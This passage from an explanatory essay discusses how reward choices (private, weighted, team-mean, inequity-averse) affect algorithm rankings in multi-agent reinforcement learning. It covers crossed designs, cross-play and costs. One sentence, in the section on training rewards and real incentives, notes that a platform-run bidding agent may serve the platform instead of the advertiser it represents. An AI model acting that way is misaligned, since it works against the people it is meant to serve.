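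The inequity-averse reward can create a kind of game that none of the usual arms includes. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 − 5β, which is worse than the 3 from cooperating once β exceeds 0.4. Cooperating with a defector yields −5α, which is worse than the 1 from defecting. Above that threshold for β, each player does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. No fixed weight D allows both, because mutual cooperation requires a D of at least 2/3 and mutual defection a D of at most 1/4. An algorithm unusually good at finding the better of two equilibria might therefore show its advantage only in the inequity-averse arm.

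The best answer to this problem is to choose arms by the behaviour they favour. Apart from ties, a player in this game does best by always defecting, always cooperating, doing the opposite of the other player, or matching the other player. Weights below 1/4 favour defecting, weights above 2/3 favour cooperating, weights in between favour doing the opposite, and inequity aversion favours matching, so four arms can cover all the patterns. Larger games have far too many patterns for this. Six agents have 30 weights between them, and a graded series that raises all the weights together tests only one path through the possible combinations. Agents can also have different types of reward from one another, and three types can be assigned to three agents in 27 ways.

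Some incentives do not fit a fixed reward formula. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), agents learn how much reward to give one another, so their rewards change as they learn. Other incentives require new actions, which changing the reward cannot add. Pant and Yu note that their environments cannot represent price undercutting or sabotage, because an agent chooses only how much to contribute.

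If a ranking is the same under private, weighted and team-mean rewards, this supports the claim that it holds for incentives ranging from selfish to fully shared. It provides little evidence about agents that are rewarded when others fail. This limitation matters less when the ranking reverses, because one reversal refutes the claim that the ranking never depends on the reward.

### Mechanism classes that differ in several ways

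Suppose the reward affects a ranking strongly in collective action environments and weakly in trust environments. It is tempting to conclude that collective action makes algorithms more sensitive to the reward. But the classes in Coopetition-Gym also differ in other ways:

| Mechanism class | Agents in each of its five environments | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 | 92 |
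| Trust | 2, 2, 2, 2, 5 | 98 |
| Collective action | 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 102 |
| Reciprocity | 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 123 |

Pant and Yu list one trust environment with two agents in one place and five in another. Five is consistent with their count of nine two-agent environments. ISAC's returns are ten to twenty times as high in collective action as in the other classes. The classes also overlap, since the reciprocity environments include interdependence and trust. More environments of the same kinds would make the averages more precise, but they would not separate the effect of the mechanism from the effect of the number of agents.

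A crossed design would. The experimenter builds one environment in which the mechanism can be switched on or off, and runs both versions with two agents and with five. In each version, the experimenter measures how far A's lead over B falls between the private arm and the team-mean arm. The results might be:

| | Mechanism off | Mechanism on |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 5 | 6 |
| Five agents | 11 | 12 |

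Switching on the mechanism adds 1 to the fall, and adding three agents adds 6. Without the crossed design, the experimenter might have only the two-agent version without the mechanism and the five-agent version with it. The fall would be 5 in the first and 12 in the second, and the experimenter could attribute all 7 points of difference to the mechanism.

Crossing these with two episode lengths gives eight versions of the environment. With two arms, two algorithms and ten seeds, that is 320 runs. Every run helps to estimate the effects of the mechanism, the number of agents and the episode length. To keep payoff scale out of the comparison, the experimenter can set the total payoffs for no contribution and full contribution to the same two values in every version.

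Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used a crossed design to study cooperation between language models. Their "mechanisms" are additions to a game, such as repeating it or letting the players agree on payments. They tested each one on the same four social dilemmas with the same six models. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07 without a mechanism, 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with a mediator who could act for the players, and 0.80 with contracts. The games and models were the same throughout, so they cannot explain these differences. But each mechanism combines several changes. Contracts came with a round of proposals and a vote, and the experiment does not show how much those steps contributed.

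### Is a new reward a new problem?

A sceptic could say that a reward-type ablation refutes nothing, because each arm is a different game and losing one does not cast doubt on a win in another. This objection is strongest for algorithms built for a specific purpose. If a method exists to sustain cooperation between selfish agents, a team reward removes the problem it was designed to solve, so losing to a simpler method under that reward is not a defect.

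Pant and Yu reply that an environment's rules are separable from its reward, and that readers can mistake a result about the combination of the two for a result about the algorithms. They accept that the importance of a reversal depends on what the reader wants to infer. They are mainly concerned about practitioners who pick the winning algorithm from a published table and then use it with a different reward.

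Both sides are right about some claims. Suppose A beats B with a team reward but loses with private rewards:

| Published claim | Effect of the reversal |
|---|---|
| A beats B on this benchmark with a team reward | None |
| A usually beats B in multi-agent tasks | Weaker, but one reversal does not refute it |
| A beats B whether or not agents share rewards | Refuted |
| A beats B because it copes better with noise from shared rewards | Somewhat stronger |

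A reversal supports the last claim, which implies that A's advantage will shrink when the shared reward is removed. The same result can therefore be evidence for an explanation and against a general ranking.

The relevance of a reward-type ablation also depends on how other researchers use the original result. *Avalon-M1* cites the finding that independent PPO matched more complex methods in StarCraft as a precedent for training language-model agents on one collective reward. It limits the finding to team rewards on those benchmarks. If independent PPO fell behind with individual rewards, the precedent would be no weaker, because *Avalon-M1* also uses a team reward. The bigger difference is between StarCraft units and language models, and a reward-type ablation does not test whether the finding holds across it.

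### Training rewards and real incentives

The people who use an agent may want something other than what its training rewarded. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), software agents make choices about people's electricity use. The agents received a bonus during training when both sides cooperated, and they learned to take turns, which lowered their total costs. But their owners pay for the electricity and don't receive the bonus. If an owner could save money by switching to a selfish agent, the good result in training might not last.

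Tewolde and colleagues simulated this kind of switching, with users moving step by step to whichever language model earned a higher payoff. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the more cooperative models died out and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. Whether people keep using cooperative agents can therefore depend on the rules where the agents are deployed, and an ablation of the training reward doesn't change those rules.

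An agent's stated goal may also differ from its owner's. Advertisers, for example, already give automated bidders goals and spending limits. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) points out that an advertiser can sometimes gain by misreporting its limits to its own bidder, and that a bidder run by the platform may serve the platform instead of the advertiser.

Language models add a further complication because they have habits before the experiment begins. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, gave four model-driven agents roles in environmental policy games, such as an industrialist and an activist. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured pollution. When the prompt described each role's motives, the agents almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they were shown the full payoff table. When the prompt left out those descriptions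 but included the table, two Qwen models reached it 65–90% of the time, while the Llama and Mistral models still did not. This experiment changed prompts and involved no training, so it shows only that a model can disregard incentives it has been told about.

Training on a reward has a stronger effect. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families, each on its own payoff, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. All of them started out more cooperative than a purely greedy player, but all drifted towards greedy play.

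Yet some habits survive a change of reward because the agent hardly ever tries the alternative. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in small language models playing a puzzle game. The training method makes a group of attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training can therefore reinforce a new action only through groups in which at least one attempt uses it and wins. With about 10 such groups expected per run, one run in ten learned the action. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did. When the action was too rare, training reduced its frequency further.

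By the same arithmetic, an ablation could be misleading. Suppose the team-mean arm rewards an action only when two agents try it together, and each agent tries it independently in 1% of attempts. Both then try it in one attempt in 10,000. The standard runs in the puzzle experiment had 6,400 groups of 16 attempts, so about ten groups would contain a success. If the rule carries over to two agents, the agents would never learn the action in about nine runs in ten. The private and team-mean arms would then look alike, even though their incentives differ.

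An experimenter can guard against this by measuring how often the untrained model takes the actions each arm rewards, and repeating the ablation with a second model. If the operator's real incentive is known, one arm should use it as the reward.

### Meeting unfamiliar partners

In a normal ablation, agents trained on a team reward play with other agents trained on a team reward. Piche and colleagues also mixed them. In their game, two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins, which are worth more to one player than to the other in each round. Some agents learned from their own payoffs and others from the sum of both players' payoffs. The table gives the average payoff per round of the agent named in each row:

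| | Partner trained on own payoff | Partner trained on summed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on own payoff | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| Trained on summed payoffs | 17.5 | 49.9 |

An agent trained on its own payoff earns more than one trained on the summed reward with either kind of partner, though only slightly more when the partner was trained on the summed reward. A same-arm comparison would miss this because it would include only the 27.5 and the 49.9, which make the summed reward look far better. Two developers who each choose a reward for their own agent therefore face a prisoner's dilemma.

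Changing the partner can also reverse a ranking of algorithms when the reward stays the same. Piche and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how an agent's actions affect what its partner learns, in agents that still learned from their own payoffs. Paired with copies of themselves, these agents earned 41.6 per round, while ordinarily trained agents earned 27.5. But against an ordinary selfish agent, they earned 26.2, while another ordinary agent earned 27.5. The second gap is small but about 2.6 times its standard error.

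Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent games from 2021, directly tests how well agents cope with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents first train in a game and then play it alongside a background population they have never met. Because the agents already know the game, the test isolates the effect of the new partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 such test scenarios. Melting Pot changes the partners while an ablation changes the reward, so neither test can replace the other. Melting Pot's results also depend on which background populations the designers chose.

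Training partners can even determine what effect a reward appears to have. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for guessing a hidden fact correctly, for agreeing with their neighbours, or for a mixture of the two. When only agreement counted, the whole population gave the same answer from the first step, regardless of the evidence. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels of the two answers for individual agents, so that no group could fix an answer in advance, the population often split into opposing clusters under the same reward. An ablation without the swaps would have suggested that rewarding conformity leads to universal agreement.

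The simplest remedy is to add *cross-play*, as *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) does by pairing agents from separate training runs and testing them without further learning. For a two-player game, an ablation with two algorithms, two arms and ten seeds produces 40 agents, which make 780 different pairs that can all be tested without extra training. If one operator will train and run every agent, as in a warehouse of robots, same-arm partners are the right test and cross-play between arms matters much less.

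### What it costs

Pant and Yu spent about $10,250 on their main experiments, or roughly $1.20 for each of the 8,683 runs with a learning curve. At that price, an ablation of two algorithms in one environment would cost:

| Design | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, 10 seeds | 40 | $48 |
| Two arms, 40 seeds | 160 | $192 |
| Eight arms, 10 seeds | 160 | $192 |
| Eight arms, 10 seeds, both algorithms retuned in every arm | 736 | $883 |

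The second and third designs use the same amount of compute but are good for different things. In the earlier example with true gaps of +8 and −3, using forty seeds instead of ten raises the chance of detecting the reversal from 44% to 91%. Eight arms can show roughly where a large reversal happens, but they may miss a small one.

Costs rise quickly with more environments or slower algorithms. Running the last design in twenty environments would cost about $17,700, more than Pant and Yu's entire project. Their slowest combination, M3DDPG in the Apache environment, took about 92 hours per seed, so the experiment would take nearly four days even with every run in parallel. Experiments with language models cost even more. Piche and colleagues used eight seeds for their main results but only three when they removed parts of their method.

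Faster software helps with small networks. Guo and colleagues rewrote social-dilemma games to run on graphics processors and trained agents at least 50 times as fast as with Melting Pot's standard software. Seier and colleagues can train 1,000 agents in about half an hour on a single processor, so 160 such runs would take about 80 hours.

Two arms are enough when the claim is about two specific situations, such as each firm running its own agent and a single operator running all the agents. They are also enough to refute a claim that the reward makes no difference. An experimenter with a limited budget can therefore start with two arms and many seeds, and add graded and control arms only if the ranking reverses or the claim covers the weights in between.
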